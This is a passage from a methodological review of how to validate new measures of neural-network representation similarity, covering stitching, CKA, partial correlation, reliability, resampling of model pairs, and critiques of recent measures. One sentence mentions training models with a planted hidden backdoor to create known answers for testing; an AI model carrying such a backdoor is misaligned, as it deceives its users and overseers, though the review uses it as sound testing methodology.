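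Stitching also fails a more basic check. Balogh and Jelasity stitched layers within the same network and asked which layer best matched each one. The answer should always be the layer itself, as it was for CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance. Stitching picked the correct layer 64% of the time in ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer. They attribute this to training on the task, which pushes the stitching layer to produce activations that the receiver classifies correctly even though they are unlike any it normally gets.

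*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) recommends direct matching instead of training the stitching layer on the task. Direct matching uses least squares, without labels, to fit the layer to reproduce the receiving network's own activations for the same inputs. It passed the self-matching check every time. Between separately trained networks, choosing the layer with the best stitched accuracy found the corresponding layer 66% of the time in ResNet-18, but only 12% of the time in the transformer, where guessing would find it about 8% of the time.

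Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, object that direct matching is too strict, because it also penalises errors in directions that the receiver's later layers ignore. They address the problem of different features another way:

1. For each training image, start from random noise and adjust it until the sender represents it almost exactly like the original.
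2. Train the new layer on these artificial images, using the receiver's own response to them as the target.
3. Measure on ordinary images how closely the stitched network's predictions agree with the receiver's.

An artificial image contains whatever the sender responds to, but not necessarily anything else. If the receiver relies on other features, it responds differently to the artificial image than to the original, and the new layer learns a poor match. With this change, networks trained to use different features no longer appeared misleadingly similar. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations (small changes to an image designed to cause errors) were also less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested. The experiments cover only ResNet-18 on small or low-resolution images. Text would require a different way of generating inputs, because tokens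 can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can.

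## What a new measure must show

Three claims about a new measure are easy to confuse: that it describes something, that it predicts something and that it explains something.

A measure describes something if its score corresponds to a definite property of the activations, such as the number of dimensions that two layers share. Researchers can show this with an exact definition, a known chance level and correct results in cases where they already know the answer. The measure doesn't have to relate to behaviour or beat another measure.

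A measure is predictive if its score improves forecasts of a functional difference between two models, such as a gap in accuracy. The evidence must come from models that the researcher did not use to design or tune the measure. A researcher who claims that the measure adds to existing ones must also show that it improves on forecasts made from the baselines alone.

A measure explains a difference in behaviour between networks if the property it measures causes that difference. The evidence for this is an intervention that changes the property, holds other possible causes fixed and changes the behaviour. Accurate predictions aren't enough, because a third factor, such as the amount of training, can change both the score and the behaviour.

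Even with millions of observations, the model that predicts the data best may not be the one that explains them best. In simulations by Avitan and Golan, the wrong model often predicted best. The errors were systematic, with some models repeatedly predicting best on data generated by others. Avitan and Golan attribute this mainly to the fitted linear map, which changes each representation's geometry, and to the number of effective dimensions after fitting.

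No single source sets out a full standard for new measures, so the nine steps below are a synthesis, with sources cited where they exist.

### From the question to the chance level

The first step is to state which activations the measure compares, on which inputs, and which transformations should leave the score unchanged, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a score is wrong. Ding and colleagues note that researchers have designed measures from incompatible intuitions, for example about whether a unit should match one other unit or several. Once the transformations are stated, testing the score takes minutes. Researchers can apply a random rotation, a uniform rescaling and a random invertible map to one set of activations and check that the score changes only where it should. This catches scores that change when someone has only renumbered or rotated the units.

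The second step is to check algebraically whether the new measure is an old one under a new name. Linear CKA itself equals the RV coefficient from 1976. More recently, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measures how well an open model can stand in for a closed one, using the r² between their log-odds on yes-or-no questions. This r² is linear CKA for two one-unit layers, and the paper presents its scores as projections of CKA onto a task. When the algebra is hard, it can help to plot the new measure against the old one for a few thousand varied pairs of matrices. If all the points lie on one curve, the new measure adds no information to the old one.

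Sometimes one measure only limits another. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a linear CKA close to 1 forces a small Procrustes error, if the Procrustes fit allows rescaling as well as rotation. A small error then forces accurate ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), because the rescaled rotation is one of the maps the regression could choose. So when CKA is nearly 1, a small Procrustes error and accurate regression are not separate findings. But regression can also be accurate when CKA is low.

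The third step is to test the measure on synthetic pairs of representation matrices in which the property takes known values, including zero, and check whether the measure recovers them. This detects measures that respond to something else, such as width. Avitan and Golan stress that the simulated noise must be realistic, and note that earlier tests mostly used noiseless activations. They tuned their simulated judgments to be as predictable as human ones, which match the majority of other people's answers 67.8% of the time. Ding and colleagues suggest also obtaining known answers by training models with a planted difference, such as a hidden backdoor.

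Simulations can expose flaws in a measure's design, as Florian Braun (2026; not the Braun of the steering experiments) found in *Excess Separability*. Braun wanted to find out whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions in training, by testing how well a linear probe separates them from comparable questions the model had not seen. Simulations overturned three of the original design choices. For example, one simple version of the statistic had a false-positive rate that ranged from 3% to 99%, depending on the size of the control set.

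The fourth step is to report the measure's chance level, computed from shuffled data, and its reliability, so that readers don't mistake noise for a finding. Reliability is the correlation between the measure's scores for the same models on two separate sets of inputs, where 1 means no noise.

A test of repeatability has to include every estimated part of the procedure. Florian Braun's statistic subtracts a correction for surface differences between the two sets of questions, and the permutation test treated that correction as fixed. Re-estimating it on different random splits gave a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation distribution. The p-value of the only significant result then rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The simulations missed this because their surface features drove the differences between questions, while in real text those features were only a proxy.

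### Equal treatment and plain covariates

The fifth step is to give the baselines the same data and tuning as the new measure. If the researcher used validation data to choose the layer, kernel width or number of components for the new measure, each baseline should get the same search. Otherwise, the new measure could do better because of tuning alone. Avitan and Golan note that Kornblith and colleagues did not cross-validate the more flexible measures in their well-known layer-matching test, so overfitting may explain why those measures failed when layers had many units.

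The choice of baselines matters too. Procrustes distance did well in tests by Ding and colleagues, who observe that two of the main papers on CCA do not mention it and that the paper on CKA discusses it only in an appendix. They warn against a bias towards recent methods.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, provide a good model for this step. They tested whether probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder add anything to ordinary probes on activations, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks:

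1. Collect five baseline methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and try ten settings for each.
2. For each task, choose the method that does best on validation data and record its score on test data.
3. Add the new method to the collection and repeat the choice.
4. Compare the two test scores.

With plenty of balanced data, selection on validation data picked the new method for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, it picked the new method for up to 40 tasks, again without an average gain. Selection on the test data would have made the new method look useful, because the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate true performance. The same procedure works for similarity measures if whole models replace examples.

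The sixth step is to include model size, activation norm, layer index and task accuracy as simple covariates, to check whether the measure is only an indirect reading of one of them. The same problem arises with measures meant to predict how well a network generalises to new data. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) notes that changing a training setting can change both a measure and generalisation, making them correlate without a direct link. It therefore tests whether the two are still related among networks with the same settings. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) applies this idea to a geometric measure and finds that, for some batch sizes, learning rate strongly influences the measure's correlation with generalisation.

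*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) objects that the 2019 test holds only two settings fixed at a time, so another setting may still be the common cause of the correlation. Holding all of them fixed would leave almost nothing to vary. The paper recommends checking whether a relation holds under each change of settings, because an average over many changes can hide the cases where it fails.

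*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* finds that pairs of language models with higher CKA cooperate better in games such as guessing each other's words, and it controls for a good set of covariates. CKA remained the strongest predictor of cooperation after the analysis controlled for identical models, model family, shared tokenizer and difference in size. A separate analysis controlled for the gap in benchmark scores. These analyses don't compare CKA with other similarity measures, so they don't establish that it predicts cooperation better than another measure would.

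### Incremental value

Let r_ny be the correlation between the new measure and the outcome, r_by that between the baseline and the outcome, and r_nb that between the two measures. If the new measure were related to the outcome only through the baseline, r_ny would equal r_nb × r_by. Both common formulas for incremental value start from the difference, r_ny − r_nb × r_by.

The partial correlation is the correlation that remains after removing from the new measure and from the outcome whatever the baseline predicts linearly:

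partial correlation = (r_ny − r_nb r_by) / √((1 − r_nb²)(1 − r_by²))

Added R² is the increase in the share of outcome variance that a linear regression explains when the new measure joins the baseline:

added R² = (r_ny − r_nb r_by)² / (1 − r_nb²)

Suppose the new measure correlates with the outcome at 0.6, the baseline correlates with it at 0.7, and the two measures correlate at 0.8.

1. The baseline accounts for 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the new measure's 0.6, which leaves 0.04.
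2. The partial correlation is 0.04 / √(0.36 × 0.51) = 0.09.
3. The added R² is 0.0016 / 0.36 = 0.004, so the regression explains 49.4% of the variance instead of 49.0%.

A paper that reported only the 0.6 would make the new measure look like a strong predictor. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.09 with 80% probability takes about 900 independent observations. Added R² needs a correction in small samples because it can never be negative on the data used for fitting. With 45 independent observations, a column of random numbers would add 0.51 / 43 = 0.012 on average, three times what the new measure adds. On held-out data, a useless measure tends to lower R².

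With several baselines and covariates, the partial correlation is the correlation between the residuals from regressing the new measure on all of them and the residuals from regressing the outcome on all of them.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, report a striking real case. Causal Tracing is a method for locating where a language model stores a fact. It disrupts the input, restores the original activations at one layer and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Researchers had used it to choose which layer to edit when they wanted to change a fact. Hase and colleagues edited 652 facts in the model GPT-J at several layers, and predicted the success of each edit:

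| Predictors | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Layer number, as a category | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

The tracing effect adds 0.001 to what the layer number alone explains. The success rate was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the layer number probably predicts success mainly by identifying that one layer. Among edits at layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and success was −0.13, whereas researchers had assumed it would be positive.

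The way covariates enter the analysis can change the result as much as their presence does. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a measure of how differently two models write. They compress the models' responses to the same prompts together, and subtract what response length and character frequencies would predict. The outcome is how often the two models choose the same wrong answer, averaged over ten benchmarks. The rival measure is semantic distance, which compares the meanings of the responses by using an embedding model:

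| Held fixed | Correlation with shared wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | −0.269 |
| Accuracy gap | −0.053 |
| Average accuracy and gap, as raw values | −0.077 |
| Average accuracy and gap, as ranks | −0.148 |
| The same, plus semantic distance from a small embedding model | −0.216 |
| The same, plus semantic distance from two stronger embedding models | −0.128 and −0.106 |

The correlation is negative in every row, but its size varies fivefold. Tieman and Markou justify using ranks by showing that accuracy has a curved relation to both variables, which a correlation on raw values doesn't capture. A report should give results for several such choices, as theirs does.

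When two measures overlap heavily, a partial correlation can have the opposite sign to the ordinary correlation. In the worked case, if the new measure correlated with the outcome at 0.5 instead of 0.6, the partial correlation would be −0.14, although higher scores would still go with higher outcomes overall. Similarly, semantic distance had a correlation of −0.02 with shared errors when accuracy was held fixed, but +0.16 after also controlling for the compression measure. The second number describes only the part of semantic distance that the compression measure does not share, so it doesn't mean that models with different meanings fail together.

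### Two noisy readings of one quantity

Controlling for a baseline removes only what the baseline measured. If the baseline is noisy, a second noisy measurement of the same quantity will appear to add new information.

Suppose an underlying quantity correlates with the outcome at 0.7. The baseline and the new measure each reflect only this quantity plus independent noise, and each has a reliability of 0.8.

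1. Noise lowers each measure's correlation with the outcome to 0.7 × √0.8 = 0.626.
2. The two measures correlate with each other at 0.8.
3. The partial correlation is (0.626 − 0.8 × 0.626) / √(0.36 × 0.608) = 0.27.
4. The added R² is 0.125² / 0.36 = 0.044, ten times as much as in the worked case.

The new measure helps only because averaging two readings cancels some of the noise, and recomputing the baseline on fresh inputs would have helped just as much. About 55 independent observations are enough for a partial correlation of 0.27 to be statistically significant.

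Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, analysed this problem for the social sciences. In their example, hot weather raises both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Over 120 simulated days, sales and deaths correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which have a reliability of 0.4, leaves a correlation of 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales wrongly appeared to predict deaths beyond the effect of heat.

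More data makes the problem worse, because the spurious remainder is more likely to be statistically significant in a larger sample. Westfall and Yarkoni consider two measurements of one quantity, each with a reliability of 0.8, where the quantity correlates with the outcome at 0.5. With 300 observations, more than 65% of regressions wrongly indicate that both measurements contribute separately. The error rate is highest at moderate reliability, usually between 0.3 and 0.7, because very noisy measurements rarely produce a significant result.

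A reliability of 0.8 is realistic for CKA. Ciernik and colleagues found that CKA scores from two image datasets correlate at 0.756 on average. This suggests a similar reliability, although part of the disagreement between the scores reflects real differences between the datasets.

The simplest remedy is a more reliable baseline. Averaging four independent readings raises the reliability from 0.8 to 0.94 and lowers the spurious partial correlation from 0.27 to 0.10. A baseline can also measure its target poorly, however many inputs it uses. Semantic distance may have had this problem in Tieman and Markou's study, where using stronger embedding models reduced the compression measure's partial correlation by up to half. But a version of their measure that removes each model's average level from both sides kept a correlation of about −0.25 or stronger with all three embedding models, so a weak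 baseline doesn't explain the whole effect.

A second remedy is to calculate how reliable the baseline would have to be for the result to hold. Noise in the baseline shrinks both r_nb and r_by by the square root of its reliability, so dividing their product by the reliability corrects for it. The numerator of both formulas then reaches zero when the reliability equals

r_nb r_by / r_ny

In the worked case, the threshold is 0.56 / 0.6 = 0.93. If the baseline's reliability is below this, the corrected partial correlation is negative and the new measure's small advantage disappears. In the example with two readings of one quantity, the formula gives exactly 0.8. The formula assumes that the baseline's noise is unrelated to the new measure, so the two should use separate inputs.

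Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat each score as a noisy reading of an underlying variable and estimate the relations between those variables. A researcher with only one reading of each variable can try a range of assumed reliabilities and report where the conclusion changes. Westfall and Yarkoni reanalysed data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. In theory, the two scales for extraversion measure the same trait, as do those for conscientiousness and for openness. In ordinary regressions, both scales for a trait often seemed to contribute separately to predicting behaviour, but in models that corrected for noise they almost never did.

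The correction requires much more data. When the baseline overlaps strongly with the new measure, an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.2 takes about 200 observations if the baseline is perfectly reliable, 400 if its reliability is 0.8 and 2,300 if it is 0.4. Few studies compare that many models. A control that needs less data is to compute the baseline again on different inputs and add the result as if it were the new measure. The new measure should add clearly more than this second baseline does.

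Showing that a new measure is better than a baseline requires testing the difference between their partial correlations. It is not enough that the new measure is significant and the baseline is not. Westfall and Yarkoni show that this reasoning can have a false-positive rate of 50% to 65% when the two measures are equally good. Tieman and Markou compute the difference, and its interval excludes zero with two of the three embedding models but not with the third.

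### Forty-five pairs from ten models

Ten models form 45 pairs, and each model appears in nine of them. If one model has unusual activations, this affects all nine of its scores, so the 45 scores are not independent.

Tieman and Markou write a pair's score as a constant plus one effect for each of the two models, with variance σ_g², plus a remainder specific to the pair, with variance σ_e². The average over all pairs of M models then has variance

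4σ_g² / M + σ_e² / (M(M − 1)/2)

The first term depends on the number of models, so adding pairs without adding models barely reduces it. Among their 38 models, model effects account for 59% of the variance in the compression measure and 61% to 85% of the variance in the outcome. Suppose a pair's total variance is 1 and model effects account for 60% of it, so that σ_g² = 0.3 and σ_e² = 0.4. With ten models, the average over all 45 pairs has a variance of 0.12 + 0.009 = 0.129, about the same as an average of eight independent observations.

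Correlations between two sets of pair scores are affected less, but still considerably. As for activation changes, their spread under chance follows from a participation ratio. With ten models and the same 60% share in both sets, the covariance matrix of the centred pair scores has 9 eigenvalues of 2.8 and 35 of 0.4, so its participation ratio is about 20. The standard deviation of a chance correlation is then 1/√20 = 0.22. A correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level, whereas the usual formula for 45 observations gives 0.29.

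The Mantel test avoids the problem by shuffling whole models:

1. Put the new measure's scores into a table with one row and one column per model, and do the same for the outcome.
2. Put the models of one table in a random order, using the same order for its rows and columns.
3. Recompute the correlation over the 45 pairs.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the shuffled correlation is at least as large as the real one.

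Each shuffle reorders whole models, so scores that share a model stay together. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses this test to check whether models with similar geometry also favour the same methods for detecting unusual inputs. With four models there are only 24 orders, so the p-value can't fall below 0.04. To test whether a new measure adds information beyond the baselines, the researcher should regress it on them and shuffle the table of residuals, because shuffling the outcome would also break its link with the baselines.

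Intervals should come from resampling whole models. Tieman and Markou draw 38 models with replacement, form all pairs of different models among them and recompute the partial correlation, repeating this 2,000 times. In 300 simulations with no true relation, their 95% interval excluded zero 3% of the time rather than the expected 5%, so it is slightly too wide. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* instead fits a regression with a random effect for each model, which accounts for a model's tendency to cooperate with everyone. But the regression has no term for the pair, and each pair played every game several times with the same CKA, so the reported p-values may be too small.

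The seventh step, predicting a functional difference on held-out models, must account for the same dependence. This step detects measures that fit only the models used to develop them. If a random split puts pairs A–B and A–C in the training data and B–C in the test data, the test contains no new model. Holding out three of ten models instead leaves 21 pairs for training and 3 for testing, with the 21 pairs that combine a training model and a test model unused. Fine-tuned versions of one base model should stay on the same side of the split, as should members of one model family.

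Dependence also arises between models that share seeds and between layers of a single network. Ding and colleagues trained 100 language models, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds, and acknowledge that ordinary p-values are invalid for them because the models share seeds. Scores for different layer pairs are not independent either, because the residual stream makes neighbouring layers similar. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) therefore resamples such scores in blocks instead of using an ordinary t-test.

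### Intervening, and fixing the analysis beforehand

The eighth step, needed only for a causal claim, is to change the measured property and see whether behaviour changes. This catches a common cause that the covariates missed. The intervention should leave the baselines and other likely causes unchanged, and the control should be a change of equal size that doesn't affect the property, such as erasing a random subspace. If the property matters, larger changes to it should usually have larger effects. For example, Davari and colleagues trained networks to have very different CKA scores but nearly the same accuracy, which is good evidence that CKA between layers does not itself determine accuracy.

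Hase and colleagues note that researchers often validate a location by editing it and seeing the behaviour change. This doesn't show that edits work better where the measure is higher, or that the location is necessary or the best one to edit. In GPT-J, edits worked at the layers that Causal Tracing had suggested, but they also worked at nearly all the others. Hase and colleagues then designed an editing task to resemble Causal Tracing as closely as possible. The tracing effect was related to success on that task, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better. Anyone making an explanatory claim therefore has to specify which behaviour it explains.

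The ninth step is to fix the analysis before seeing any outcomes. This guards against trying many analyses and reporting only the best. Four ways of summarising layers, three kernels and five outcomes give 60 possible analyses. If these were independent and there were no real effects, three would be significant at the 5% level on average, and the chance of at least one would be 95%. The plan should name the layer, inputs, outcome, covariates, exclusion criteria and the result that would count as failure. Florian Braun's paper includes such a plan for its next experiments, with criteria for rejecting the hypothesis and a computing budget. Its procedure also gives no verdict when the two sets of questions differ too much on the surface, so a researcher can't explain away a bad comparison afterwards.

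### Measures that do not predict better

A measure can be useful even if it predicts nothing better than CKA does. It may take less compute or need less access. The scores in *Surrogate Fidelity* need only the probabilities that a closed model returns, whereas CKA needs its activations. A measure may also be simpler or easier to reason about. The centred kernel distance, for example, is easier to reason about because it has an unbiased estimator. Hase and colleagues still regard Causal Tracing as a reasonable method that has taught researchers something about how models store facts, although it doesn't help them choose where to edit. Judging measures by prediction alone also tends to favour flexible ones, even though they tend to pick out the wrong model.

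These are good reasons to use a measure, but they need their own evidence and don't show that it captures something the baselines miss. If a measure is supposed to be as good as CKA with less computation, the researcher should set a largest acceptable loss, such as 0.02 in held-out R², and show that the whole interval for the loss lies below it. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because small studies rarely find significant differences. *Surrogate Fidelity* checks its scores against CKA on ten pairs of models, but this is weak evidence because the pairs are drawn from only five models, four of them from one family. A theoretical advantage should lead to something the old measure did not provide, such as a proof or a correct prediction about an untested case.

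### Checklist

| Step | What the researcher should be able to show | Needed for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Question and invariances | A written question, and scores before and after a random rotation, rescaling and invertible map | Any claim |
| 2. Algebra | A derivation or plot that separates the measure from cosine similarity, subspace distance, CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance | Any claim |
| 3. Known answers | Correct recovery on synthetic data with realistic noise, including cases where the true value is zero | Any claim |
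| 4. Chance and repeatability | A threshold from shuffled data, and the reliability of the new measure and every baseline on separate inputs | Any claim |
| 5. Equal treatment | The same inputs, search over settings and validation data for every measure | Prediction, explanation |
| 6. Plain covariates | Results with model size, activation norm, layer index and task accuracy held fixed, as raw values and as ranks | Prediction, explanation |
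| 7. Held-out prediction | Partial correlation and added R² on unseen models, intervals from resampling whole models, and a baseline reliable enough for the result to hold | Prediction, explanation |
| 8. Intervention | A change in behaviour when the property changes, and a smaller one after an equally large control change | Explanation |
| 9. Plan | A dated plan, written before anyone saw the outcomes, that states what would count as failure | Prediction, explanation |

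## How recent measures fare against the baselines

### Diffusion geometry

Diffusion geometry describes a dataset by a random walk among its points. Each step tends to lead to a similar point, so longer walks show coarser structure. *From Layers to Networks* applies this idea to neural representations and tests it on the ReSi benchmark against 24 older measures.

The method starts from a layer's centred Gram matrix K for n inputs, whose rows and columns sum to zero. It multiplies K by a number α and adds 1/n to every entry. Each row then sums to 1, and if α is small enough to leave no entry negative, the entries can serve as probabilities of stepping from one input to another. Multi-scale CKA compares two layers after t steps. AD-CKA (for "alternating diffusion") takes one step in each of several layers, so it compares whole networks. AD-DistCorr does the same with distance correlation, a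 relative of CKA that uses distances instead of inner products.

A little algebra shows what the extra steps do:

1. Because K's rows and columns sum to zero, the cross terms vanish, and t steps give a table with 1/n in every entry plus αᵗKᵗ.
2. Centring removes the 1/n, and CKA's normalisation removes αᵗ.
3. Multi-scale CKA is therefore the cosine between Kᵗ and Lᵗ, which is ordinary CKA with every component's variance raised to the power t.

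Extra steps make small components matter even less. With two steps, a shared component with 50 times the variance of another counts 6.25 million times as much, compared with 2,500 times in CKA. AD-CKA compounds the weights across layers in a similar way, so a component with twice the variance of another in each of five layers counts 1,024 times as much, compared with 4 times in CKA. Outliers such as first tokens should therefore distort these measures more than they distort CKA.

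The main results are rank correlations between similarity scores and differences in behaviour, for models that differ only in their random seed:

| Outcome and model | Best new variant | Best of 24 baselines | Linear CKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, accuracy, BERT | 0.43 (AD-CKA) | 0.35 | −0.06 |
| Film reviews, accuracy, SmolLM2 | 0.58 (AD-CKA) | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Film reviews, predicted probabilities, BERT | 0.41 (multi-scale DistCorr) | 0.56 | 0.48 |
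| Film reviews, predicted probabilities, SmolLM2 | 0.74 (AD-DistCorr) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Photographs, accuracy, ResNet-18 | 0.38 (multi-scale CKA) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Photographs, accuracy, ResNet-101 | 0.18 (multi-scale CKA) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Photographs, accuracy, VGG11 | 0.32 (AD-DistCorr) | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Photographs, accuracy, VGG19 | 0.19 (AD-DistCorr) | 0.11 | −0.20 |

A new variant leads in seven of the eight rows. The comparison is demanding because the best of 24 noisy scores tends to be high by luck. AD-CKA alone averages 0.33 over the eight rows, while the best single baseline, Procrustes distance without rescaling, averages 0.24.

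However, the paper gives no intervals for these leads, and each score comes from only ten models, which form 45 pairs. In the earlier example with ten models, chance correlations had a standard deviation of 0.22. Most of the leads are 0.08 or less, so they could easily be noise.

The choice of layers is a more serious problem. The baselines use only the last hidden layer, as ReSi prescribes, but the AD variants use a different set of layers for each model and test. For BERT, they use five layers spread through the network when the outcome is accuracy, and the last two when it is predicted probabilities. The paper treats this difference as a finding about transformers, but it doesn't describe choosing the layers on separate data. BERT provides 13 sets of activations, which allow more than 7,000 combinations of up to eight, so searching among them could by itself put the AD variants ahead of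 the baselines.

The appendix allows a check, because it repeats the language tests with the same layers on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. These are averages over both models and both outcomes:

| Measure | Film reviews | MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AD-CKA | 0.52 | −0.10 |
| Linear CKA | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Procrustes distance without rescaling | 0.38 | 0.28 |

AD-CKA's advantage disappears on the second dataset. Across three models and three outcomes on MNLI, no new variant beat the best baseline, although one tied with it.

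The six new variants' scores in ReSi's shortcut test on BERT also look too good. They ranged from 0.96 to 1.00, while none of the 24 baselines scored above 0.64. But ordinary Gaussian CKA, which is not among the 24, also scored 1.00. Each multi-scale score is two-thirds ordinary similarity and one-third the two-step version, so such a large jump from linear CKA's 0.38 is surprising. The new measures and the baselines may have been tested under different conditions.

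The best evidence for AD-CKA comes from the antonym and number tests that Ding and colleagues set as a challenge. AD-CKA used all eight layers in these tests, which avoided having to choose among them. Its correlation with differences in accuracy was 0.41 on antonyms, compared with 0.24 for Procrustes distance. On numbers, the correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.12 for CKA.

Even here the baselines are at a disadvantage. Their figures are averages of eight correlations, one per layer, whereas AD-CKA combines the layers before the correlation is computed, which cancels some noise. Suppose each layer's CKA correlates at 0.23 with the outcome, and the scores of different layers correlate at 0.5 with each other. Averaging the eight CKA scores first would raise the correlation with the outcome to 0.23 × 8 / √(8 + 56 × 0.5) = 0.31. AD-CKA should be compared with this averaged score.

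*From Layers to Networks* also gives scores for two older measures, RTD and IMD, that compare the topology or overall shape of the activations. Each averages 0.09 over the eight rows of the main results, compared with 0.22 for CKA. RTD gets a perfect score for separating graph networks by how heavily their training inputs were altered, while CKA gets 0.75. Comparing topology may therefore help with particular questions, but it isn't a better general predictor than CKA on this benchmark.

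### Stretching of the input space

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, argue that CKA and Procrustes distance can miss differences in how networks compute, because they compare the positions of activations in the layer. Their alternative, metric similarity analysis (MSA), compares how two networks stretch the space of inputs:

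1. Describe the inputs by a few continuous coordinates, such as two angles.
2. At one input, compute the Jacobian J, a table of how fast each unit's activation changes with each coordinate.
3. Form G = JᵀJ. For any small step v in the inputs, vᵀGv is the squared length of the resulting activation change.
4. Divide this squared length in one network by the squared length in the other, and find the largest and smallest ratios over all directions of v, λ_max and λ_min. The distance at this input is 1 − √(λ_min/λ_max).
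5. Average the distance over the inputs.

If one network responds three times as strongly as the other to the first coordinate and equally strongly to the second, the ratios are 9 and 1 and the distance is 0.67. If it responds three times as strongly to both, the distance is 0. Rotation does not change the MSA distance, nor does rescaling all directions equally, even if the scale factor varies from input to input.

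Rolling up a flat sheet shows how far MSA and Procrustes distance can disagree. Rolling doesn't stretch the sheet, so the MSA distance between the flat and rolled versions is 0. After k turns, the Procrustes distance with the best rescaling (on a scale from 0 to 1) is √(1 − 4/(k²π² + 1)), or 0.80 for one turn and 0.99 for five. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino regard the two versions as the same computation. But the layers of this roll overlap exactly, so after five turns five different inputs share the same point and no probe could distinguish them, even though the MSA distance is still 0. A spiral roll avoids the overlap, but a linear probe could still recover the original coordinate poorly.

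The opposite case is a flat sheet with tiny, very rapid ripples. As the ripples shrink, the activations approach those of the smooth sheet and Procrustes distance goes to 0, but the slopes become so steep that the MSA distance goes to 1. Unless the next layer is extremely sensitive, its output would be almost the same for both sheets. So MSA distance can also be large when the difference has almost no functional effect.

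MSA detects a difference in trained networks that the usual measures nearly miss. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained networks with 500 hidden units to sort points in a plane into two or five classes. Some started with small random weights, which leads to "rich" learning, where the network learns features of the task. Others started with much larger weights, which leads to "lazy" learning, where the network stays close to its random start. The two kinds were almost identical by Procrustes distance, but by MSA they were much less similar to each other than networks of the same kind with different seeds. On closer inspection, the rich networks had changed the geometry near the class boundaries.

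MSA similarity also fell steadily as more of three settings (seed, task and learning regime) differed between the networks, but CCA and RSA similarity did not. In another experiment, where networks had to remember two angles, a trained recurrent network had the same RSA similarity to trained and untrained state-space models, while MSA similarity reflected both architecture and training.

These results hold outside constructed surfaces, but they don't show that MSA is the simplest way to distinguish rich networks from lazy ones. The initial weight scale was 0.1 in the rich networks and 10 in the lazy ones, so a simple measure such as weight size might separate them just as well. Rich networks usually generalise better, but the experiments don't test whether MSA predicts how much better. According to the paper, how this geometry relates to a network's outputs is an open question.

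The paper's comparison of MSA with Gaussian CKA is a good example of checking a new measure algebraically. With a very narrow kernel and many inputs, Gaussian CKA, like MSA, depends only on the matrices G, but it combines them differently. In two dimensions, multiplying one diagonal entry of G by 4 and dividing the other by 4 lowers this CKA to 0.8, and so does multiplying both by 4. MSA gives these two changes different distances, 0.75 and 0 respectively. However, the CKA calculation uses the same kernel width for both networks. With the usual median-based width, uniform rescaling leaves Gaussian CKA at 1, so it can also distinguish the two changes.

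MSA needs the network's derivatives and a continuous description of the inputs, while CKA needs only activations. Text has no natural description of this kind, but Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino create one for the image generator Stable Diffusion XL by interpolating between prompt embeddings. MSA is always 0 when there is only one input coordinate.

### A strong surface-feature rival

Florian Braun's contamination probe might separate seen from unseen questions only because the two sets differ in topic, style or length. Braun therefore builds as strong a baseline as possible from features that can't reflect the model's memory. The baseline combines averaged token embeddings, sequences of three to five characters, counts such as length and punctuation, and word probabilities from another model that has not seen the questions.

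The comparison used Pythia models and a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose training text deliberately included questions from the PIQA benchmark:

| Two sets compared | Accuracy of the rival | Result of the activation test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia passages from before and after a cutoff date (WikiMIA) | 85.5% to 85.6% | No verdict, because the texts differ too much |
| Training and validation text from the Pile | 49.0% to 52.1% | No sign of memory in four tests |
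| PIQA questions included in training and others withheld at random | 50.8% to 51.5% | No sign of memory in four tests, after correcting for baseline noise |

This casts doubt on an earlier result by Liu and colleagues, whose activation probe had an AUC of 0.70 on WikiMIA. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) A classifier that uses no information about what the model memorised can separate those passages better, although it was trained on labelled examples from both sets and Liu and colleagues' probe was not. When both sets of questions came from the same benchmark and did not differ in date, their probe's AUC was only 0.52 to 0.54.

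Subtracting the rival's accuracy from the probe's had proved unreliable in simulations, so Florian Braun uses a weighted sum of the probe's accuracy at each layer. The weights sum to zero, which cancels any constant added to the accuracy at every layer. The test then subtracts the same sum for two groups of unseen questions. For example, if accuracy rises from 60% at the first layer to 66% in the middle for the suspect questions, and from 58% to 62% for the two unseen groups, the rises are 6 and 4 points. The 2-point difference is possible evidence of memory.

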